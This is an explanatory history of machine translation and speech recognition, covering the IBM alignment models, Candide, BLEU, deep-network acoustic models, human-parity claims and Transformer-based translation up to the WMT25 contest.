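In *A Statistical Approach to Machine Translation* (1990), Brown, Cocke and colleagues attributed the disappearance of the statistical approach to weak computers and a lack of machine-readable text, rather than to the theoretical objections researchers had raised. By 1990 computers were about 100,000 times as fast as in 1950. The Canadian parliament's translations had existed on paper for generations, but IBM could now get about 100 million words of the English text, with the French, in machine-readable form. A program matched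 sentences mainly by length and extracted some three million pairs, about 99 per cent of which were translations of each other.

### Learning which words correspond

The pairs do not mark which French word translates which English word, a correspondence that the IBM group called an alignment. A person could count word translations easily if the alignments were known, and could guess the alignments if the word translations were known. The EM (expectation-maximisation) algorithm, a general form of the training procedure for hidden Markov models, starts with neither and improves both in turn. Its simplest use in translation can be worked by hand with two sentence pairs:

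- the house / *la maison*
- the flower / *la fleur*

Let t(f|e) be the probability that the English word e produces the French word f. There are three French words, so every t starts at 1/3. Each round has three steps.

1. **Share out each French word.** Within a sentence pair, the program divides each French word among the English words in proportion to their current values of t. In the first pair, "the" and "house" both have a t of 1/3 for *la*, so each receives half of it. They also receive half of *maison* each. The second pair works the same way.
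2. **Add up the shares.** "The" has received half of *la* twice, half of *maison* and half of *fleur*, which makes 2 in all. "House" has received half of *la* and half of *maison*, which makes 1.
3. **Divide by the totals.** For "the", the new value for *la* is 1/2, and the values for *maison* and *fleur* are 1/4 each. For "house", *la* and *maison* both get 1/2.

The program now favours *la* for "the", because the two words occur together in both pairs. "House" is still tied between *la* and *maison*, but the second round breaks the tie. When the program divides *maison* between the two English words, t is 1/4 for "the" and 1/2 for "house", so "house" receives two-thirds of it.

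| English word | French word | Start | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | *la* | 1/3 | 1/2 | 3/5 |
| the | *maison* | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/5 |
| the | *fleur* | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/5 |
| house | *la* | 1/3 | 1/2 | 3/7 |
| house | *maison* | 1/3 | 1/2 | 4/7 |
| house | *fleur* | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |

The program comes to pair "flower" with *fleur* in the same way that it pairs "house" with *maison*. Further rounds strengthen these pairings, and the program builds a small dictionary without being given one.

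This is Model 1 of five in *The Mathematics of Statistical Machine Translation* (Brown, Della Pietra and colleagues, 1993). Model 2 adds probabilities for the positions of words, since a word near the start of an English sentence usually corresponds to one near the start of the French. Model 3 adds a word's fertility, the number of French words it produces, which is usually two for "not" (*ne* and *pas*). Model 4 lets the position depend on the kind of word, and Model 5 rules out impossible arrangements, such as two words in the same place. The group trained the models in order, starting each from the previous model's results, because training is guaranteed to find the best values only for Model 1.

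The results closely reflected the text. For "hear", the program gave *bravo* a probability of 0.992 and the ordinary verb *entendre* only 0.005. English-speaking members of parliament shout "Hear, hear!" where French speakers shout "Bravo!", so the program learned that one "hear" produces *bravo* and the other usually produces nothing.

### Candide

In the group's first translation test, Brown and colleagues limited the vocabulary to 1,000 English and 1,700 French words and trained the translation model on 117,000 sentence pairs. Of 73 new French sentences, the system translated 35 (48 per cent) reasonably and 27 into ungrammatical English. One translation that should have read "You need all the help you can get" became "You need of the whole benefits available." Even this restricted model had 17 million parameters, whereas the main memory of a large computer in 1966 held about a million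 characters.

Berger, Brown and colleagues (1994), in *The Candide System for Machine Translation*, describe the system that grew out of this work. They trained its translation models on 2.2 million sentence pairs, which took 3,600 processor-hours, or ten days on fifteen workstations. Candide translated 45 of 100 short parliamentary sentences correctly in 1992 and 62 in 1993.

By 1994 Candide contained a good deal of hand-made linguistics, although Hutchins describes it as based purely on statistics. Before translating, it replaced French verbs with their infinitives and tense markers, and it rearranged English to look more like French, so that "my aunt's pen" took the word order of *le stylo de ma tante*. It translated names and numbers by rule. Most of the word choice and ordering was still statistical.

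### The ARPA tests

ARPA paid for Candide and two competing projects. Pangloss, built by three American universities, used linguistic rules and stored knowledge, and Lingstat, built by the speech company Dragon Systems, mixed rules with statistics. The agency wanted to compare the three systems with one another and with commercial products, although they translated from different languages.

The first test, in 1992, had two parts that the organisers later dropped. In one, professional translators put English news articles into French, Spanish and Japanese, the systems translated them back, and readers answered questions about the content. But nobody could tell whether a mistake came from the system or the human translator. In the other, a panel of translators graded the output as if a person had written it, but such experts were hard to recruit and rarely agreed.

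White and O'Connell (1994), in *Evaluation in the ARPA Machine Translation Program*, explain the replacement. Eleven native English speakers, who did not need to know the original language, gave marks from 1 to 5. For fluency, they judged whether each sentence was good English. For adequacy, they read an expert's translation, split into fragments, and judged how much of each fragment's meaning appeared in the system's version. They also took a multiple-choice comprehension test. The organisers applied the fluency and adequacy measures to the 1992 output as well. The table gives the scores for French into English, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

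| | Fluency, 1992 | Fluency, 1993 | Adequacy, 1992 | Adequacy, 1993 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systran | 0.466 | 0.540 | 0.686 | 0.743 |
| Candide | 0.511 | 0.580 | 0.575 | 0.670 |
| Novice translators, unaided | – | 0.833 | – | 0.840 |
| Novices using Candide's output | 0.819 | 0.838 | 0.837 | 0.850 |

Candide wrote better English than Systran but conveyed less of the meaning. Readers also scored higher on Systran's texts in the 1993 comprehension test, 0.813 to 0.729. These scores fit Bar-Hillel's warning about smooth sentences that hide mistakes. However, Systran had been in development for more than twenty years and Candide for about five. People translated far better than either system, but novices who started from Candide's output took about five-eighths of the time they needed unaided.

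In January 1994 the organisers invited 13 commercial and institutional systems, and 30 evaluators made 23,060 judgements. Candide scored 0.524 for fluency and 0.638 for adequacy. Socatra's commercial system, XLT, beat it on all three measures. Candide's scores look lower than the year before because the lowest mark now counted as 0 instead of 0.2. On the new scale its 1993 fluency score would have been 0.475, so its fluency had improved.

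Candide was therefore a serious competitor but not yet the best system. The next test, in August 1994, left out human-assisted translation because the results depended too much on the translators' skill and the design of their tools. By then two of Candide's leading researchers, Peter Brown and Mercer, had left IBM for a hedge fund.

### Phrases instead of words

Brown and colleagues had already noticed a basic weakness in their models, which could produce several French words from one English word but not one French word from several English words. "To go" corresponds to *aller*, yet the model had to derive *aller* from "go" and nothing from "to". The models also translated each word independently of its neighbours, so "run" had the same possible translations in "run the program" and "run the race".

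Around 2000, researchers including Franz Josef Och at Aachen solved much of this problem by translating in phrases, meaning any short runs of words, whether or not they are grammatical units. The program first uses the IBM models to align the words. It then collects every pair of phrases in which no word inside the pair is linked to a word outside it. For example, in "the green house" and *la maison verte*, "the" is linked to *la*, "green" to *verte* and "house" to *maison*. The program collects "green house" with *maison verte*, already in the right order, as well as each single word and the full phrase. It cannot collect "the green", because the matching French words are on either side of *maison*, which is linked to "house".

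The probability of a phrase translation is then a fraction. If "green house" is paired with a French phrase 40 times, and 30 of those times the phrase is *maison verte*, the estimate is 0.75. To translate a new sentence, the program tries many ways of cutting it into known phrases, translating them and changing their order, and uses the language model to help choose the result. In 2003 Och, Philipp Koehn and Daniel Marcu reported that phrases of up to three words gave most of the benefit.

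A phrase supplies some of the context that Weaver had wanted in 1949. Translating by phrases took much more memory than translating by words, and it needed more parallel text, because any particular three-word phrase is rare. Koehn collected the proceedings of the European Parliament in eleven languages, which gave researchers a good deal of parallel text in languages besides French and English.

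### BLEU

Phrase-based systems have many settings to adjust, and their developers needed to know every day whether a change had helped. The ARPA method was impractical for this because it required a roomful of people to make hundreds of judgements each. Speech researchers could count wrong words, but translation researchers could not do the same because a sentence has many good translations.

In 2001 Kishore Papineni and colleagues at IBM proposed a measure called BLEU, which compares a machine's output with one or more human translations. For runs of one, two, three and four words, it calculates what fraction of the runs in the output also occur in the human version. No run can count more often than it occurs there, so a program cannot score well by printing "the the the". If these fractions are p₁ to p₄, the score is

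BLEU = B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^¼

where B penalises output that is too short. If the output has c words and the human translation has r, B is 1 when c is at least r and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise.

Suppose the human translation is "the toy box was in the children's pen" and the machine produces "the toy box was in the pen". All seven words of the output occur in the human version, as do five of its six two-word runs, four of its five three-word runs and three of its four four-word runs. The product of these fractions is 1/2, and its fourth root is 0.841. The output has seven words instead of eight, so the brevity penalty B is 0.867 and the score is 0.841 × 0.867 = 0.73.

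If the machine prints "the toy box was in the writing pen", which has the wrong kind of pen, the fractions are 7/8, 5/7, 4/6 and 3/5. Their product is 1/4, and the score is 0.71. BLEU hardly distinguishes the error that Bar-Hillel built his argument on from a good translation. A correct sentence in different words, such as "the toybox lay inside the playpen", scores 0.

Papineni's group intended the measure for whole collections of text, where such accidents tend to average out. In its first trial, BLEU ranked two human translators and three machine systems in the same order as human judges did. DARPA soon adopted a version of it for its annual translation tests, which gave the field a counterpart to word error rate. But in 2006 Chris Callison-Burch, Miles Osborne and Koehn showed that BLEU underrated Systran compared with statistical systems. Systran did not choose its words by their frequency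 in similar texts, so its output matched the human version less often even when people thought it was good. Some of the apparent advantage of statistical systems over rule-based ones therefore came from the measure.

A computer in 1966 could easily have calculated BLEU scores, but ALPAC's scientists had no stock of machine-readable human translations, and no two research groups were working on the same test. Carroll's raters therefore judged every sentence by hand.

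### Google, 2006

In the late 1990s the public began using machine translation on the web, mainly through the search engine AltaVista, which offered Systran's translations free. Google also used Systran at first. Och joined the company and led development of a statistical system, which Google launched in April 2006 for translation between Arabic and English. Google's engineers trained the language model on billions of words, far more than Candide had used, and could spread the work over a very large number of computers. In 2007 Google replaced Systran with its own system for its other languages too.

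Hutchins (2010) concluded in *Machine Translation* that methods based on collections of text, particularly the statistical ones, dominated research in the 2000s but had not solved the problem. Prószéky wrote in 2014, in *Almost fifty years after the (first?) ALPAC report*, that the history of the 1950s and 1960s was repeating itself. Developers had added word endings, then syntax and then meaning to the statistical systems, as their predecessors had done with rules, and each time the results were "still not good enough".

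## Neural networks take over speech recognition, 2009–2026

Statistical speech recognition had also stalled by the mid-2000s. Conversation was the hardest of its standard tests, because people talking to each other hesitate, slur and restart sentences more than people reading aloud. According to Nguyen, Stüker and Waibel (2021), in *Super-Human Performance in Online Low-latency Recognition of Conversational Speech*, the first statistical systems to attempt conversation got more than half the words wrong. Researchers worked mostly with Switchboard, a collection of telephone calls in which two strangers discuss a set topic. Xiong, Wu and colleagues (2017) report in *The Microsoft 2017 Conversational Speech Recognition System* that the word error rate on Switchboard plateaued at around 15 per cent.

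The systems also handled unfamiliar input badly. *Research Developments and Directions in Speech Recognition and Understanding, Part 1*, the 2009 review, reports that accuracy dropped significantly when a recording differed even slightly from the training data. The systems tended to transcribe a word outside their vocabulary, often the most informative one in the sentence, as a common word that sounded similar.

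### A deep network inside the old system

These recognisers still used hidden Markov models, whose states represented the parts of each sound in a particular context. They used a Gaussian mixture to score how well a moment of sound fitted a state. The mixture was a sum of bell-shaped curves placed where that state's measurements had clustered in training.

Hinton, Deng and colleagues (2012), in *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition*, explain two weaknesses of this method. A mixture assumes that each measurement comes from one curve, so it cannot efficiently represent two things happening in the sound at once, whereas a network can use different hidden units for each. Mixtures also gain little from looking at neighbouring moments, because their simple curves work best on numbers that do not depend on one another.

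Researchers had tried networks with one hidden layer around 1990, but the gains were too small to displace Gaussian mixtures. The new method kept the hidden Markov model and replaced only the mixture:

1. An existing recogniser matches each moment of the training recordings to a state, which supplies the right answers.
2. The network learns by back-propagation to name the state. Its input is typically 11 successive measurements, covering about a tenth of a second, and it gives a probability for each of up to several thousand states.
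3. The program divides each probability by how often that state occurs in the training data.
4. The hidden Markov model and the language model search for the best sentence as before.

The third step is necessary because the network estimates P(state | sound), while the hidden Markov model uses P(sound | state). Dividing the network's estimate by P(state) gives P(sound | state), apart from a factor that is the same for every state. Suppose the network gives silence a probability of 0.6 and the middle of an "s" a probability of 0.3. If silence makes up 20 per cent of the training data and that part of "s" only 0.5 per cent, the scores are 0.6/0.2 = 3 and 0.3/0.005 = 60. The sound fits "s" twenty times better, although the network gave silence the higher probability.

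The first successes came in 2009, on a small collection of read sentences called TIMIT. Hinton's group in Toronto measured the percentage of individual sounds, rather than words, that a system got wrong. A six-layer network got 22.4 per cent wrong. An eight-layer one got 20.7 per cent wrong when the researchers gave it a less processed form of the sound. Engineers had designed the usual processing to discard detail that Gaussian mixtures could not use, but the network did better with that detail.

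TIMIT's test has only 192 sentences, and gains on it had often failed to carry over to larger tasks, so Microsoft, IBM and Google tried the method on their own systems. In 2012, Hinton and colleagues from Toronto and the three companies wrote a joint review, which gives these error rates. The older system had the same training data unless otherwise noted in the table.

| Task | Group | Training speech | Gaussian mixture | Deep network |
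|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switchboard calls | Microsoft | 309 hours | 23.6% | 16.1% |
| Newer telephone calls | Microsoft | 309 hours | 27.4% | 18.5% |
| Bing voice search (whole sentences wrong) | Microsoft | 24 hours | 36.2% | 30.4% |
| Broadcast news | IBM | 50 hours | 18.8% | 17.5% |
| Google voice input | Google | 5,870 hours | 16.0%, with far more data | 12.3% |
| YouTube videos | Google | 1,400 hours | 52.3% | 47.6% |

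The most striking results were on the Switchboard telephone recordings. The network made fewer errors than an older system that got 17.1 per cent of words wrong, although the older system had trained on 2,000 hours of speech, more than six times as much, and made several passes over each recording. The gain on broadcast news was much smaller, and the network still got nearly half the words from YouTube wrong.

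Microsoft's experiments on Switchboard also help explain why the attempts around 1990 had disappointed. A network with one hidden layer and 43.6 million weights got 26.0 per cent of words wrong, which was worse than the Gaussian mixture. Adding neighbouring moments of speech to its input cut the error rate to 22.4 per cent, and arranging about the same number of weights in seven hidden layers cut it to 17.1 per cent. Layer-by-layer training, the method that had revived interest in deep networks in 2006, lowered the rate by less than one percentage point.

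Some of these results came before the 2012 ImageNet contest, so they are harder to attribute to a fashion for neural networks. The companies had spent years tuning the systems they were replacing.

### From sound to text with one network

The hybrid systems still needed a pronunciation dictionary, a separate language model and an older recogniser to label the training data. Later systems train one network to turn sound directly into text. In one design, the network outputs a letter or a blank at each moment, and a rule merges repeated letters and then drops the blanks. With _ for a blank, "tt_oo_o" becomes "too". Training adds up the probabilities of all the sequences that reduce to the correct transcript, so nobody has to mark when each letter is spoken. In a second design, one part of the network encodes the recording and another writes the transcript piece by piece, choosing each piece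 from the encoded sound and the text so far. OpenAI's Whisper, released in 2022, works this way and learned from 680,000 hours of recordings and transcripts from the internet. The part that writes the transcript also learns which words usually follow which others, so it acts as a language model and can produce fluent text that nobody spoke.

### The claims of human parity

In October 2016 Microsoft announced that its recogniser had matched professional transcribers on telephone calls. Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016), in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, began by asking how many mistakes people make. Researchers usually cited a human error rate of 4 per cent, but that figure came from a "personal communication" with no data behind it.

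Microsoft already paid a company to transcribe dozens of hours of speech every week. One week the researchers added the standard test recordings to this work without telling the transcribers. One person typed each segment and a second corrected it. One part of the test came from Switchboard and the other from CallHome. In the CallHome recordings, friends and relatives talk about whatever they like.

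Human transcribers got 5.9 per cent of words wrong on Switchboard and 11.3 per cent on CallHome, while Microsoft's system got 5.8 and 11.0 per cent wrong. The difference on Switchboard was some 20 words out of about 21,000 and was not statistically significant. Microsoft's system combined several recognisers, which separately got between 6.4 and 7.7 per cent of words wrong on Switchboard.

IBM doubted the human figures and hired another transcription company, Appen. *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (Saon, Kurata and colleagues, 2017) describes a much more careful procedure. Three transcribers chosen for their past work each listened to the recordings several times, and a senior colleague checked all three versions. IBM's best transcriber made far fewer mistakes than Microsoft's.

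| | Switchboard | CallHome |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's transcribers, 2016 | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| Microsoft's system, 2016 | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| IBM's best transcriber, March 2017 | 5.1% | 6.8% |
| IBM's system, March 2017 | 5.5% | 10.3% |
| Microsoft's system, August 2017 | 5.1% | – |

Saon and colleagues concluded that parity was within reach on Switchboard but a "distant dream" on CallHome. IBM's figures somewhat overstate human accuracy, because IBM picked the best of the three transcribers by their scores on the test itself. But the claim of parity on CallHome still fails, because even IBM's weakest transcriber, before any checking, had an error rate of only 8.7 per cent, lower than either company's machine.

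Microsoft's researchers replied that human accuracy depends on effort. In *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription*, Stolcke and Droppo (2017) pointed out that IBM's transcribers made 12 to 18 listening passes in all, and that more people could have done better still. Microsoft had wanted to match ordinary commercial transcription, a reasonable standard that supports a narrower claim than the word "human" suggests. Microsoft reached IBM's stricter figure on Switchboard in August 2017, but its report that month gives no result for CallHome.

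Stolcke and Droppo also found that people and machines both tended to get short words such as "and", "is" and "it" wrong, and made more mistakes with the same speakers. At a conference, they showed visitors pairs of faulty transcripts and asked which one a person had typed. The visitors were right 188 times out of 353, or 53 per cent, which is close to guessing. The main difference was that the machine often wrote "uh-huh" when the speaker had said "uh". People say "uh-huh" to tell the other person to carry on and "uh" to ask them to wait, so they rarely confuse the two.

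One reason to doubt that the result would extend beyond Switchboard was that, as Saon and colleagues noted, 36 of the 40 test speakers also appeared in the training data, where a network could learn their voices. Stolcke and Droppo found that the machine got 5.9 per cent of words wrong for those speakers and 7.5 per cent for the other four. Human transcribers, who had not trained on any of the voices, showed a similar gap (6.0 against 7.7 per cent). This suggests that the four were harder to understand, although four speakers are too few to be sure.

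The other objection has held up better. Nearly all the training calls were between strangers, like those in the Switchboard test, and the machine lagged furthest behind IBM's transcribers on calls between friends. According to NVIDIA's *Microsoft Sets New Speech Recognition Record*, Microsoft's team listed noisy rooms with distant microphones, accents, and languages with little training data as unsolved. A later version of the 2016 paper has the more cautious title *Toward Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* and limits the claim to cases with "sufficient matched training data". *Arabic Speech Recognition by End-to-End, Modular Systems and Human* (2021) repeated the comparison in Arabic and found people still ahead by 3.5 points on average.

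### Recognition in 2025 and 2026

Switchboard scores are now of little use for judging which system is better. *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (2025) points out that the only correct text for a conversation is what human transcribers wrote, and transcribers disagree with one another. Once a machine's error rate is close to the rate of disagreement, a lower error rate may only mean that its transcript is closer to one transcriber's.

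Srivastav and colleagues (2025) describe today's main public comparison of speech recognition systems in *Open ASR Leaderboard*. They set up the leaderboard partly because most tests used short clips of English. By 27 March 2026 it covered 86 systems from 26 organisations on 12 speech datasets. Its founders found that no system was best at everything. *Position* (2026), a paper on the evidence behind state-of-the-art claims, compares 39 of the systems on eight English tests.

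In July 2025 NVIDIA's Canary-Qwen took first place on the English tests with an average word error rate of 5.6 per cent. The average hides a wide range:

| Speech | Word error rate, July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Audiobooks, clear recordings | 1.6% |
| Audiobooks, harder recordings | 3.1% |
| Speeches in the European Parliament | 5.7% |
| Meetings | 10.2% |
| Company earnings calls, with many accents | 10.4% |

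So recognition of read speech is close to solved, while systems transcribing meetings still make about one error in every ten words. Noise also raises the error rate. In NVIDIA's own tests with added noise, the rate was about 2 per cent when the speech had ten times the power of the noise, and about 30 per cent when the noise had three times the power of the speech.

Accents matter less than they did, at least in quiet recordings. *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* tested five recognisers on English speakers with six first languages. The best had an error rate of about 5 per cent on read sentences and about 6 per cent on stories told freely. Speech affected by a disability remains harder to recognise. The Speech Accessibility Project, which collects recordings from people with conditions that affect speech, ran a competition in 2025 with more than 400 hours of recordings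 from over 500 people. The winning team trained its system on this kind of speech and got 8.1 per cent of words wrong. Ten of the 22 teams did no better than an unmodified version of Whisper.

Language coverage has grown very quickly. The leaderboard's multilingual test covers only German, French, Italian, Spanish and Portuguese, but in November 2025 Meta released a recogniser for more than 1,600 languages. Meta reported that for 78 per cent of these languages, it got fewer than 10 per cent of characters wrong. That standard can still allow many wrong words. If one character in ten is wrong and the errors fall at random, about 40 per cent of five-letter words contain a mistake.

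Older systems misheard words, but single-network systems sometimes invent whole sentences. Allison Koenecke and colleagues reported in 2024 that about 1 per cent of the segments they had run through Whisper in 2023 contained phrases or sentences that nobody had spoken. Some 38 per cent of these inventions were harmful, for example because they described violence that the speaker had not mentioned. The problem was more common for people with aphasia, a language disorder, who tend to pause for longer. OpenAI has changed Whisper since, so the rate may be different now. The word error rate is a poor guide to this danger because it counts an invented threat the same as a few extra instances of "the". *Revisiting Parity of Human vs. Machine Conversational Speech Transcription* (Mansfield, Ng and colleagues, 2021) had already examined which kinds of words people and machines add or leave out.

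### Pierce's typewriter

Pierce argued in 1969 that a machine able to type whatever anyone said would need a native speaker's intelligence and knowledge of English. Microsoft's experiments support him on one point, that knowledge of the language helps a great deal. With one of its acoustic models, replacing a language model based on runs of four words with neural ones cut the error rate on Switchboard from 8.6 to 6.6 per cent.

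But this was knowledge of which words tend to occur together, learned from text. Nobody at Microsoft claimed that the system understood the calls. Geoffrey Zweig, one of its builders, said in the company's 2016 announcement that the next step was to move "from recognition to understanding", and Microsoft repeated the point in August 2017. A system therefore did not have to meet Pierce's condition to transcribe telephone calls between strangers as accurately as a commercial service, or to do the easier job of transcribing read speech.

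Pierce also thought that listeners depend on knowing what a conversation is about. Microsoft tested a similar idea in 2017 by giving its language model everything both speakers had said so far. This reduced perplexity, a measure of how hard the next word is to predict, by about 15 per cent, but it lowered the word error rate only from 6.8 to 6.7 per cent. On Switchboard, at least, the sound and the current sentence were already enough to identify most of the words that the earlier conversation could have helped with.

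No machine can yet recognize "whatever anyone said," so whether Pierce's condition holds for that is still open. The newest systems also make the question harder to test. Canary-Qwen contains a general-purpose language model from the Chinese company Alibaba that was trained on far more English than any native speaker has read, and people disagree about whether such models understand text. Canary-Qwen still got a tenth of the words in meetings wrong. The best remaining evidence for Pierce may be the CallHome test, where IBM's transcribers did much better than Microsoft's. Stolcke and Droppo suggested that this was because IBM's transcribers could listen to the whole conversation, while Microsoft's heard it in short pieces.

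## Neural machine translation, 2013–2026

Statistical translation programs stored phrases, and what they learned about "the green house" did not help them with "the red cottage". A neural network learns a list of numbers for each word. Words used in similar ways end up with similar lists, so what the network learns about one phrase helps it translate similar ones. In 2013 Nal Kalchbrenner and Phil Blunsom at Oxford used a network to score whole translations produced by a statistical system. Within a year, groups in Montreal and at Google had networks that generated translations themselves.

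### One network that reads and writes

Ilya Sutskever, one of the builders of the 2012 ImageNet network, described Google's version in 2014 with Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le. They called the method sequence-to-sequence learning. It has two halves:

1. The encoder takes in the source sentence one word at a time. After each word x it calculates a new list of numbers, called its state, from the word and the previous state: hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, xₜ).
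2. The state after the last word goes to the decoder as a summary of the whole sentence.
3. The decoder gives a probability to every word in its vocabulary. The program picks a likely word and feeds it back in, and the decoder predicts the next one, until it produces a marker for the end of the sentence.

Back-propagation adjusts all the weights together to raise the probability of the human translation. Nobody has to supply alignments, a table of phrases or a separate language model.

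On English to French, five such networks averaged together scored 34.8 out of 100 on BLEU. A standard phrase-based system scored 33.3, though the best statistical entry in that year's contest reached 37.0. Feeding in the source sentence backwards raised a single network's score from 26.2 to 30.6. Sutskever and his colleagues suggested that this helped because it put the first words of the source just before the first words of the translation.

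The method's main weakness is that the summary is the same size for a five-word sentence as for a fifty-word one (8,000 numbers in Google's network), so a long sentence has to lose detail. In 2014, Kyunghyun Cho and others in Montreal found that their network's translation quality fell quickly as sentences got longer.

### Attention

Dzmitry Bahdanau, Cho and Yoshua Bengio solved this problem the same year. Their decoder keeps the encoder's state for every source word and decides, before it writes each word, which of them to use. A small network gives each source word a score for its relevance at that moment. The program converts the scores e₁, e₂ and so on into weights that add up to 1:

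αⱼ = exp(eⱼ) / (exp(e₁) + exp(e₂) + …)

The decoder then uses the weighted average of the source states, α₁h₁ + α₂h₂ + …, along with its own state. Researchers call this method attention.

For example, suppose the program is translating "the green house" and is about to write *maison*. If the scores for the three English words are 0, 1 and 2, their exponentials are 1, 2.72 and 7.39, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each by the total gives weights of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. The table gives invented weights for all three French words.

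| Word being written | the | green | house |
|---|---|---|---|
| *la* | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| *maison* | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| *verte* | 0.09 | 0.67 | 0.24 |

The largest weights reflect French word order, in which *verte* must follow *maison*. The network also gives "house" some weight when it produces *la* and *verte*, because both must agree with the feminine noun *maison*. It learned something like word alignments as a by-product of learning to translate, whereas IBM's 1993 models had to derive them separately.

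Attention raised the Montreal group's BLEU score from 17.8 to 26.8, and quality no longer dropped sharply on long sentences. A phrase-based system still scored 33.3 on the same test. Much of the difference came from the network's vocabulary, which was limited to 30,000 words in each language, with a placeholder printed for any other word. On sentences containing only words in its vocabulary, a version that had trained for longer scored 36.2, compared with 35.6 for the phrase-based system.

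### The change-over of 2015 and 2016

Rico Sennrich, Barry Haddow and Alexandra Birch at Edinburgh removed the vocabulary limit by splitting rare words into pieces, so that the network could produce words it had not seen in training. They also used untranslated text in the target language. They had a second network translate it into the source language and trained on the resulting pairs, which gave their system some of the benefit that statistical systems got from a large language model.

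In 2015 a neural system from Stanford won a contest in translating English talks into German. Luisa Bentivogli and others in Trento compared it with the statistical entries by measuring how much professional translators had to change in each translation. The neural output needed 26 per cent less editing than the best phrase-based output. It had half as many word-order errors and 70 per cent fewer errors in placing verbs. Word order had also been Systran's main difficulty with German.

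In 2016 the University of Edinburgh entered neural systems for eight translation directions in the annual contest of the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT). In seven of them, human judges ranked its system first or joint first among those that had used only the organisers' data. Google began replacing its phrase-based system soon afterwards, starting with Chinese to English in September 2016. By November its neural system handled eight languages to and from English, which covered about a third of all requests to Google Translate.

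Google's engineers used the same basic design with eight layers in each half. They asked people fluent in both languages to rate translations of 500 sentences from Wikipedia and news sites. A rating of 6 meant a perfect translation, and a 4 meant that most of the meaning survived, possibly with grammar mistakes.

| Direction | Phrase-based | Neural | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Spanish | 4.89 | 5.43 | 5.50 |
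| English to French | 4.93 | 5.30 | 5.50 |
| English to Chinese | 4.04 | 4.59 | 4.99 |
| Spanish to English | 4.87 | 5.19 | 5.37 |
| French to English | 5.05 | 5.34 | 5.40 |
| Chinese to English | 3.69 | 4.26 | 4.64 |

The new system closed 58 to 87 per cent of the gap between the old one and human translators. The engineers noted that the test sentences were isolated and simple, and warned that the system could still drop words and mistranslate names in ways a person never would.

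Neural systems did badly with little training text. In 2017, Philipp Koehn and Rebecca Knowles trained neural and phrase-based systems on English–Spanish collections of different sizes. With 400,000 words, the neural system got a useless BLEU score of 1.6, while the phrase-based system got 16.4. The neural system overtook the phrase-based one at about 24 million words.

### The Transformer

The encoder and decoder of 2016 still went through a sentence one word at a time, so a computer could not work on the tenth word until it had finished the ninth. In 2017 Ashish Vaswani and seven colleagues, most of them at Google, removed this limit with a design they called the Transformer, which uses attention within the encoder and decoder as well as between them.

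Each layer computes three lists of numbers for every word: a query, a key and a value. To update a word, the program multiplies its query by the key of each word in the sentence, number by number, and adds up the products to get a score. It divides the scores by the square root of the length of the lists, turns them into weights with the formula above, and takes the weighted average of the values. Without the division, long lists would produce such large scores that nearly all the weight would fall on one word, and the error signal would become too small to learn from. Each layer does this several times in parallel with different learned weights, so one set can follow grammar while another links a pronoun to its noun.

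Attention by itself ignores word order. It would give "pen" the same numbers in "the pen was in the inkstand" and "the inkstand was in the pen", the pair Bar-Hillel used against Weaver. The designers therefore added a pattern to each word's numbers to mark its position.

"Attention Is All You Need" introduced the Transformer in 2017 and tested it first on translation. On BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations, it scored 28.4 for English to German, two points above the best previous result. It scored 41.8 for English to French after three and a half days of training on eight graphics processors, whereas Google's 2016 system had needed 96 processors for about six days. The Transformer can process every word at once, so it suits chips that do many calculations in parallel. Most of the large language models that people now use for translation descend from it.

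### Microsoft's parity claim and its re-examination

In March 2018 Microsoft announced that it had reached human parity in translating news from Chinese to English. Hany Hassan and his colleagues had combined several Transformers and tested them on about 2,000 sentences from the 2017 WMT contest. They defined parity as no statistically significant difference between the scores of machine and human translations. Bilingual crowd workers scored each sentence out of 100, and the machine did as well as professional translators Microsoft had hired for the test.

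Two groups re-examined the published translations that year. Samuel Läubli, Rico Sennrich and Martin Volk asked professional translators to choose between the human and machine versions, both in single sentences and in whole articles. The translators preferred the machine version for accuracy 50 per cent of the time on single sentences and the human version 41 per cent, a difference that chance could explain. On whole articles, they preferred the human version for accuracy 52 per cent of the time and the machine version 37 per cent. They preferred the human version for fluency in both conditions.

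This is because many errors are visible only when sentences are read together. In one article, the machine had translated the name of a WeChat service in several ways, once as a feature of Twitter, but each sentence looked fine by itself.

Antonio Toral and others found that about half of the test sentences were English news that had been translated into Chinese for the contest. Translated text tends to be simpler and closer to the original language, so it is easier to translate back into English. When they kept only the sentences first written in Chinese, the human translations were better than the machine's. Professional translators also saw a wider gap between the human and machine translations than other raters did.

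Microsoft's result therefore held only for single sentences judged by inexpert raters, much as its 2016 claim of parity in speech recognition had held only for telephone calls between strangers. Other contests had the same weakness. In 2021 Markus Freitag and colleagues at Google had professional translators mark every error in the leading outputs of the 2020 contest, with the whole document in view. The translators clearly preferred the human translations, although crowd workers had rated some machine translations just as highly.

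### General language models

By 2023 people were also translating with general language models, which learn to predict text of all kinds. At first these models translated well only for widely used languages. Nathaniel Robinson and others found in 2023 that ChatGPT did worse than a dedicated multilingual system in 84 per cent of the languages they tested. In 2024 a general model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, won nine of the eleven language pairs in the WMT translation contest.

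That contest had become too easy. *Estimating Machine Translation Difficulty* (2025) reports that the contest's best English–Spanish systems "barely made any errors", and proposes a program that predicts from the source text alone how hard a passage will be to translate. The organisers used this program in 2025 to keep only the hardest news, speech and social media texts. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) compares 60 systems on this harder material. Professional annotators marked the errors and scored the output, judging each paragraph in the context of its document.

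Google's general-purpose model Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best system overall and beat the other models in 14 language pairs. All but one of the outside teams also used language models, mostly smaller ones that they had trained further on translation. One of these, Algharb, which has 14 billion parameters, ranked first for English to Chinese.

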